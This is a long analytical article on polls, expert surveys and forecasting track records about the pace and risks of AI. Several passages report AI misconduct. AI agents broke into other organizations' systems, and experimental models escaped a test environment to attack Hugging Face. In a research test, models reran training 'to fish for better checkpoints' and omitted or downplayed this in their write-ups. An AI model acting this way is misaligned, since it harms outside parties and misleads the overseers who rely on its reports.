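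| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |

The highest and lowest figures come from polls about a week apart. Opinion is unlikely to have changed by 22 points so quickly, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. Quinnipiac said that stopping or slowing down would allow time for safety checks, but gave no reason for carrying on. It also made stopping sound temporary. CBS News gave no reasons and set no end date, and 12% wanted to stop, compared with 30% in the Quinnipiac poll. Someone who wants companies to test powerful AI before building more of it could easily choose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll and "slow down" in the CBS News poll.

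The Fox News question was about the use of AI, which includes chatbots in schools and automated customer service, while the CBS News question was about research and development. In the months before the autumn polls, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems. Fox News had already found a majority of 59% in January, so the break-ins can't be the only reason people want AI to slow down. But because the questions were different, the rise to 64% or 71% in the autumn doesn't show that the break-ins increased support for a slowdown.

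Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that reported answers by party. Both parties have reason to cite the results in debates over regulation.

None of the five questions measures belief in radical forecasts. A teacher who thinks machines will never match a human mind, but spends every weekend reading pupils' chatbot-written essays, could reasonably answer "too fast" in all five polls. An engineer who expects superintelligence by 2035 and looks forward to it might answer "too slowly". Polls about superintelligence have the same problem. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building it, but people can oppose something they think will never exist.

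A poll question can be worded so that every answer accepts the forecast. The Elon University poll asked people to choose between two statements. In one, AI undermines people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. In the other, AI gives them greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. Sixty-four percent chose the first and 36% the second. These add up to 100%, so any respondent who expected neither outcome was still counted as believing that AI will take over a large share of human work.

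### Worry without an early date

Many people both expect superhuman AI and want limits on its development. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67% expected superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should develop it at all, or not without first confirming that it was safe and controllable. Since these shares add up to 131%, at least 31% of adults must have held both views.

Other people worry without expecting such AI soon. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of adults were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. That month, 44% of those with an opinion in Anthropic's repeat poll expected Nobel-level AI by 2030. Even if all of them were among the 73%, at least 29% of adults would have been concerned without expecting Nobel-level AI by 2030. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be about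 41%. These are rough estimates because the polls questioned different people and used different methods.

Such people need not be inconsistent. They may expect more powerful AI in the 2030s or 2040s, or take a small chance of extinction seriously. Some may think AI could threaten human survival long before it could win a Nobel Prize, for instance by helping someone make a weapon. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the break-ins earlier that year gave them reason to worry even if they didn't believe any forecast about superintelligence.

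## Economists, foreign-policy experts and other educated non-specialists

A national poll includes only a handful of economists, diplomats or mathematicians, so several research groups have surveyed such experts separately. Most of these experts do not build AI, but governments rely on some of them for advice about how it will affect jobs, growth and security.

Few of the professionals who answered these surveys seem to have dismissed advanced AI, though they had more doubts about its consequences. Economists expected fairly ordinary growth even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. National-security practitioners typically expected AGI by 2032, but most put the risk of extinction below 1%. None of the groups is a random sample of educated people. Most respondents already had some interest in AI, through their work or because they chose to attend a talk about it, and people who consider the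 subject overblown had little reason to take part.

### Advanced AI with ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a survey of 69 economists, most of whom study AI, growth or technological change. The survey also included 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

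Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like the scenarios in LEAP. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The rapid scenario is close to what Kurzweil forecast for 2029. The middle half of the economists gave it between 7% and 20%, so most thought it unlikely but did not dismiss it.

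Karger and colleagues then asked how fast the US economy would grow, both overall and if the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
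| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

If AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth of around 4% a year by 2050, about two decades after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years. At 15%, the rate superforecasters thought so unlikely in the 2022 tournament, it would double in five years. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now. They attributed only about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

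These economists accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI will become as capable as forecast, but they doubt that it will cause explosive economic growth. Even with rapid AI progress, they expect something like the growth that followed the Second World War.

The economists were less sure of these forecasts than of their overall ones. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1% in the late 2040s and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Even 7% is less than half of 15%. But most of them were describing a world they didn't expect to see by 2030, and some may not have thought hard about it before.

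When asked directly for a growth forecast, members of the public gave a median of 2.4% for 2025–29. That is less than half the 5.4% that Anthropic's economists had inferred for 2030 from other Americans' beliefs about AI. The surveys used different samples and took place months apart, but people probably don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the whole economy.

### What the economists disagree about

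Some economic models produce explosive growth. If AI can do both production and research, a country can spend its extra output on more AI, which produces more output and ideas. Karger and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek's review of models in which this feedback makes growth speed up. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labor.

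One counter-argument is that the parts of the economy AI cannot speed up will hold back the rest. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on things that are still slow and expensive to provide, such as care from a human nurse, and those things come to dominate the economy. The economists in the survey also mentioned slow adoption, infrastructure shortages, government policy and the gradual effects of earlier technologies when explaining their overall forecasts.

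Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues could test this because each respondent gave both the odds of rapid progress and the growth it would bring. If two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to add nothing and the other expects five points, their forecasts differ by a full point.

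The experts' disagreement about the long run was more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would exist. Faster AI progress alone is therefore unlikely to settle the argument. An economist who expects 3.5% growth even with superhuman AI has no reason to raise that forecast when a new model proves a theorem.

The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds. Of these, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 121 of those met the inclusion criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those on the invitation list, and only two came from a separate list of well-known economists. Giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience made little difference to the main results. As with LEAP, though, weighting can't make up for the absence of people who thought the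 subject too unimportant to spend eight hours on.

### Foreign-policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes in the spring of 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of them complete, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science, so the sample included some specialists.

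The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, begins by asking respondents to judge how advanced AI and its governance "will reshape international order by 2035". Anyone who expected AI to change little had to set that view aside before starting. CFR's published results also include no forecast of when, or whether, AI will match humans. The questions were about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems at the time, so someone who believes AGI is impossible could answer them all.

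Respondents were sharply divided over how many countries or companies would be able to build such systems in 2035. Forty-six percent expected only two or three, and 54% expected dozens. Only a tenth chose a position near the middle of the scale. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have disagreed about whether AI will keep improving mainly through larger and more expensive models, or may have understood the question differently. In a shorter article that July, CFR gave only the first explanation and called it likely, but it is still a guess because CFR reports no question about it.

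The experts agreed much more about governments. More than 80% expected the rules for AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with the technology. They also believed that military AI would make war between great powers more likely, partly because people might lose control of autonomous systems. Brandt and Segal give no percentage for this belief. Such a loss of control could be a drone attacking the wrong ship, which does not require superintelligence, so fear of it is not evidence that the respondents accept radical forecasts.

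### National-security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, did ask about AGI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, including retired generals, former White House officials and serving civil servants. IST sent 350 invitations to professional contacts and people they recommended. Of those who responded, 87% had worked for the US government and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

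IST defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems in 2032 and ASI-like systems in 2038. Respondents were far more willing to rule out superintelligence than AGI. Twenty of them, or at least 18% of those who answered, said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence. That share is not far below the quarter of AAAI Fellows who answered "never" in Etzioni's poll.

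Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but this is true of only some forecasters. LEAP's experts answered a similar question that same spring and gave 2050, even assuming that AGI comes this century. LEAP had defined AGI in detail, while IST's respondents had to decide for themselves what human-level intelligence meant. Several objected to the terms altogether. One didn't think they were "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment.

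The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so the median describes few of them well. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but the median respondent thought it probably would not.

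"Outside human control" could mean an AI agent that briefly escapes from a test, or machines that nobody can ever switch off. Most respondents seem to have had something well short of extinction in mind. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, although they expected human-level AI later than these officials did. The surveys' questions differ in wording and time limits, but expecting AGI early did not lead most of these officials to expect extinction.

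IST also reports that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of the 111. Many of the other 55 were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

### An audience that arrived worried

A survey at Harvard University shows how much self-selection can distort results. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the dangers of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the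 same questionnaire before and after the event.

Before Soares spoke, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, or about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median for a nearly identical question. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. But the audience was also unusual on a second question, which had no such instruction. Ninety-three percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. Some of the difference may come from two years of progress in AI, but the title of the talk had probably put off most people who thought the idea absurd.

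After the event, the median rose by an apparent twenty points, to the 60–80% range, while the average rose by about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median a long way. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This gives some support to Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains part of the doubt about AI risk. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Nobody checked whether the newcomers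 still held their new opinions a month later. Since the audience had chosen to come, the results don't show how a typical skeptic would respond.

### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians have had more direct evidence than people in most other professions of what AI can do in their own field. In October 2026, three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. According to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen. Seventy-six percent expected a permanent university job to be harder to get, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

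The respondents were reacting to a few months in which AI had solved several famous problems, but the survey took place before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so it doesn't capture the reaction to that. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report, more than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on one, often because they feared falling behind.

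These answers are evidence that people revise their expectations when AI succeeds at work they understand well, but the answers don't show by how much. A student whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell from 60% to 10%. The question also wasn't about AGI. A mathematician might plan to leave because they expect universities to hire fewer people, without believing that AI will soon match humans at everything else. The survey began within one department and spread from there, so students who were upset about AI may have been the most likely to fill it in and pass it on.

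Some senior mathematicians accept the same evidence and draw a more hopeful conclusion. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI gained the ability to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour. Like the Chicago Fed's economists, they largely accept AI's capabilities and expect people to keep working alongside it. They expect the profession to put less weight on who proved a theorem first and more on understanding and explaining what AI produces, and they want universities to consider talks and discussions as well as papers when hiring.

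## How the skeptics' and the enthusiasts' forecasts have turned out

The results that unsettled young mathematicians in 2026 surprised most forecasters too. Since 2022, superforecasters, AI researchers and the public have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies more often predicted advances too early, though in many cases by no more than a year. Kurzweil's forecasts have been less accurate than he thinks, but the dates of his two most famous ones, 2029 and 2045, are still in the future.

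### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the usual way to score a probability forecast, is the square of the forecast's error. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that forecasts about as well as superforecasters.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Measured by squared error, where 0 is perfect, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both did far worse than a 50% forecast,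 which would have scored 0.25. If AI had not reached gold-medal level, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007.

One bad score is weak evidence, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But participants also underestimated progress on three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The four errors were not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four questions wrong.

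Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, because the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more of their own technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

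Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The educated public did much worse, and their typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants.

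### Which tasks came early

Levermore (2023) checked 32 of the tasks that AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked conference authors to forecast, and judged that AI had achieved ten by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. If they had put every task 1.5 times further away, their score would have been 0.27, and if they had put every task 1.5 times closer, it would have been 0.29, so their forecasts were not biased in either direction at that point.

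| Task | Survey | Date for even odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Generate video from a photograph | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Win at *Angry Birds* | 2016 | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Win at *StarCraft* | 2016 | 2021 | Not done by February 2023 |
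| Fold laundry as well as people | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Arguably done in May 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The researchers gave nine of the 2016 tasks at least even odds of being achieved before 2023, and AI had achieved four of them by then. It had also achieved six that they didn't expect until around 2026. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. He admits some of his judgments were subjective.

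The errors on mathematics were much larger. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). This happened before a machine could wire a new house. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected the opposite order, with house wiring 17 years away and AI taking longer to prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem.

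### The Millennium Prize forecasts

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) notes that an unreleased model produced the solution, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused the company of wrongdoing over his own related work. That dispute is about credit and does not change the fact that AI solved the problem.

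A year earlier, LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the question officially resolves "yes", a forecast of 81% will score 0.04, one of 60% will score 0.16 and one of 30% will score 0.49.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about 20% by 2030.

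The official answer therefore cannot be "yes" before late 2028. The institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI was applied to these problems. With a similar delay, recognition would come in 2033, and the 20% forecasts for 2030 would get a good score of 0.04 even though AI had solved the problem four years before the deadline. The scores will not distinguish any panelists who gave low numbers because they had read the rules from those who doubted that AI could do the mathematics.

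Other forecasts were also too late. Seventeen users of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve one independently and have the proof published in a journal. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a date of about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panelist, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

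Todd says that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy", but events contradicted him in little more than a year.

### How each group did in 2025 and 2026

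Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd thinks anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

The clearest example is FrontierMath, on which the best AI had scored 94% by September 2026. LEAP's median expert had expected 75% at the end of 2030, and the public 50%. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, and AI reached that level in April.

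Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so going from 10% to 20% takes as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

His comparison is informal. He chose the examples with hindsight, and most of them depend on the same faster trend. He also found that AI had not yet greatly affected economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The economists who doubted that capable AI would quickly transform growth have not been proved wrong.

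Some enthusiasts did well at predicting results on benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than conference authors did.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
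|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

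The forecasters expected too much in only two rows, software faults and public concern. On software, they were a few months early. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in May in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that an Anthropic model had scored 93.9%. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so they had already seen part of the improvement.

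### Where the enthusiasts were too early

Company leaders' boldest predictions have done badly. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal was correct.

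Some of these forecasts were late rather than badly wrong. By May 2026, Clark wrote that most of the people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems. They aren't typical programmers, so this doesn't show that AI was writing 90% of all code. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer when he said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one about two months after that period ended.

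Other predictions are still open, including one by Amodei that runs to the end of 2027. At Davos in 2025, he said that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

One obstacle is original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, and Epoch compared its result with a recent human method that the model had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

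Both models also exaggerated. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. A company using such models for research would have to pay people to check everything.

The test covered only one task. The newest models did better on it, but they had probably seen the human method during training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast. At least as of autumn 2026, the test supports the PhD student who told Field and colleagues that AI would struggle to have important new ideas.

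A month later, some well-known enthusiasts decided that they had been too cautious. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, had described an intelligence explosion in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Todd estimates that events have since moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Three of the scenario's five authors then helped write *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

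They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

That estimate and the result of Epoch's test can both be right. A company can progress much faster when AI writes its code and runs its experiments, while people still supply the best ideas. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on a rough number.

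### Etzioni's ten years

When Etzioni surveyed AAAI Fellows in March 2016, none of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years. Ten years have now passed since both the survey and his article that September, and all 80 were right.

AI had nonetheless gone further than many of them probably expected. In mathematics, it may have come close to the standard in Bostrom's definition. Todd thinks it had arguably already passed human-level problem solving, and the Navier–Stokes solution is good evidence for that.

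But the definition covers practically every field, and AI fell short elsewhere. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported on a test using a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. People usually play a little better after losing a game, and an intellect far beyond the best humans should too. AI showed a similar weakness in research in the training-method test. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027, so even they did not think it already existed.

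The six Fellows who chose 10–25 years will be wrong if superintelligence has not arrived by 2041. No date can prove the 20 who chose "never" right, though its arrival would prove them wrong.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for specific years. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated about 42% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as false.

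Grades may differ partly because many predictions were about how common a technology would be. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text to computers by 2009. Dictation software existed by then, but most people still typed. A generous grader could give some credit for the software, while a strict one would mark the prediction false.

Some of the missed forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. Kurzweil expected people to be forming relationships with artificial personalities by 2019, but few were. By 2025, about 6% of US adults reported using AI for companionship, according to a LEAP figure that Wladawsky-Berger cites. If human-level AI also comes six years later than Kurzweil forecast, it will arrive in 2035, still well before most of the surveyed experts expected it.

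Both versions of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast are unresolved. Neither he nor Kapor had won their bet on the Turing test by December 2026. The broader claim, that AI will do everything a person can, looks less far-fetched than when superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. But the broader claim also covers physical work, where progress has been slower. The LEAP experts' median date was still 2050 for AI that only had to match professionals at non-physical tasks.

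### Why good short-term forecasts don't settle 2045

The people who forecast 2025 most accurately disagree about 2045. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* confirms that, among the forecasters Epoch AI reviewed, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later.

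Two forecasters can agree about the next few years and still expect very different things later. Suppose one expects a measure of AI's ability to start at 1 and double every year indefinitely. The other expects an S-curve that begins at the same pace but levels off at 1,000. After four years, the first forecast is 16 and the second is 15.8. Most tests couldn't detect that difference, so a perfect record over those four years would not help anyone choose between the forecasts. After twenty years, the first is about a million and the second is 999.

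Long-run forecasts also depend on questions that benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future test scores but disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

Still, forecasters who repeatedly underestimated AI progress have good reason to move their dates for human-level AI earlier, and people who cite superforecasters' doubts about AI should mention how far those forecasters underestimated it. These errors are evidence against late dates for particular abilities, especially in mathematics and programming. They are much weaker evidence about whether those abilities will lead to an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does all the research itself.

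## How doubt about the forecasts is used in the argument over AI risk

People who doubt radical AI forecasts often argue that because experts don't think superintelligence is near, the danger from it is speculative, and governments and researchers should concentrate on the harm AI already does. That may be good advice, but doubt about the forecasts isn't enough to support it. A distant danger isn't necessarily small, and even an unlikely one can deserve attention now if the possible loss is large and preparation takes decades.

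By 2026 the argument was also less about when powerful AI would arrive. The most prominent opponents of slowing AI down that year treated it as an extremely powerful technology, but they denied that it was dangerous or said that China would keep developing it anyway.

### From a late date to a low priority

The claim that experts doubt superintelligence is near fits most of the surveys, but it leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. On the same assumption, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which falls to about 20% after allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. An official who hears only "2050" will not plan for a one-in-five chance of AGI more than a decade earlier.

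The next step in the argument is to call the danger "speculative" because it is "not near". "Speculative" can mean distant, unlikely or poorly supported by evidence, but a late date only makes the danger distant. Dafoe and Russell argued in their reply to Etzioni that distance is a poor reason to ignore a danger.

The complaint about poor evidence is more serious. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so every claim about how one would behave relies on theory or on experience with weaker systems. This makes confident reassurance as hard to justify as confident alarm. AI can also do serious damage long before it is superintelligent. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) describes how experimental OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.

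The last step assumes that work on superintelligence takes time and money away from present harms. Sometimes it does, since a researcher can't spend the same year studying biased hiring software and how to control far more capable machines. But some measures help with both. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI was working on a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents. Such reports would be useful whether an AI agent had leaked customers' data or escaped its makers' control.

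### Why present harms might still come first

A better case for putting present harms first is that attention is limited. If a legislature has time to pass only one AI bill this year, a bill against fraud that uses faked voices would help people who are already losing money, and officials could later check whether fraud had fallen. A bill about superintelligence might regulate machines that are never built.

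AI researchers also have a long history of failed predictions. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists some of them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, thought in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist by 2000. A government that had planned around any of these forecasts would have wasted its effort.

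The archive contains only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. Some entries were also wrong about the date but not about the event. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so anyone who concluded in 1968 that it would never happen would also have been wrong.

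In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop the most influential version of the case. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

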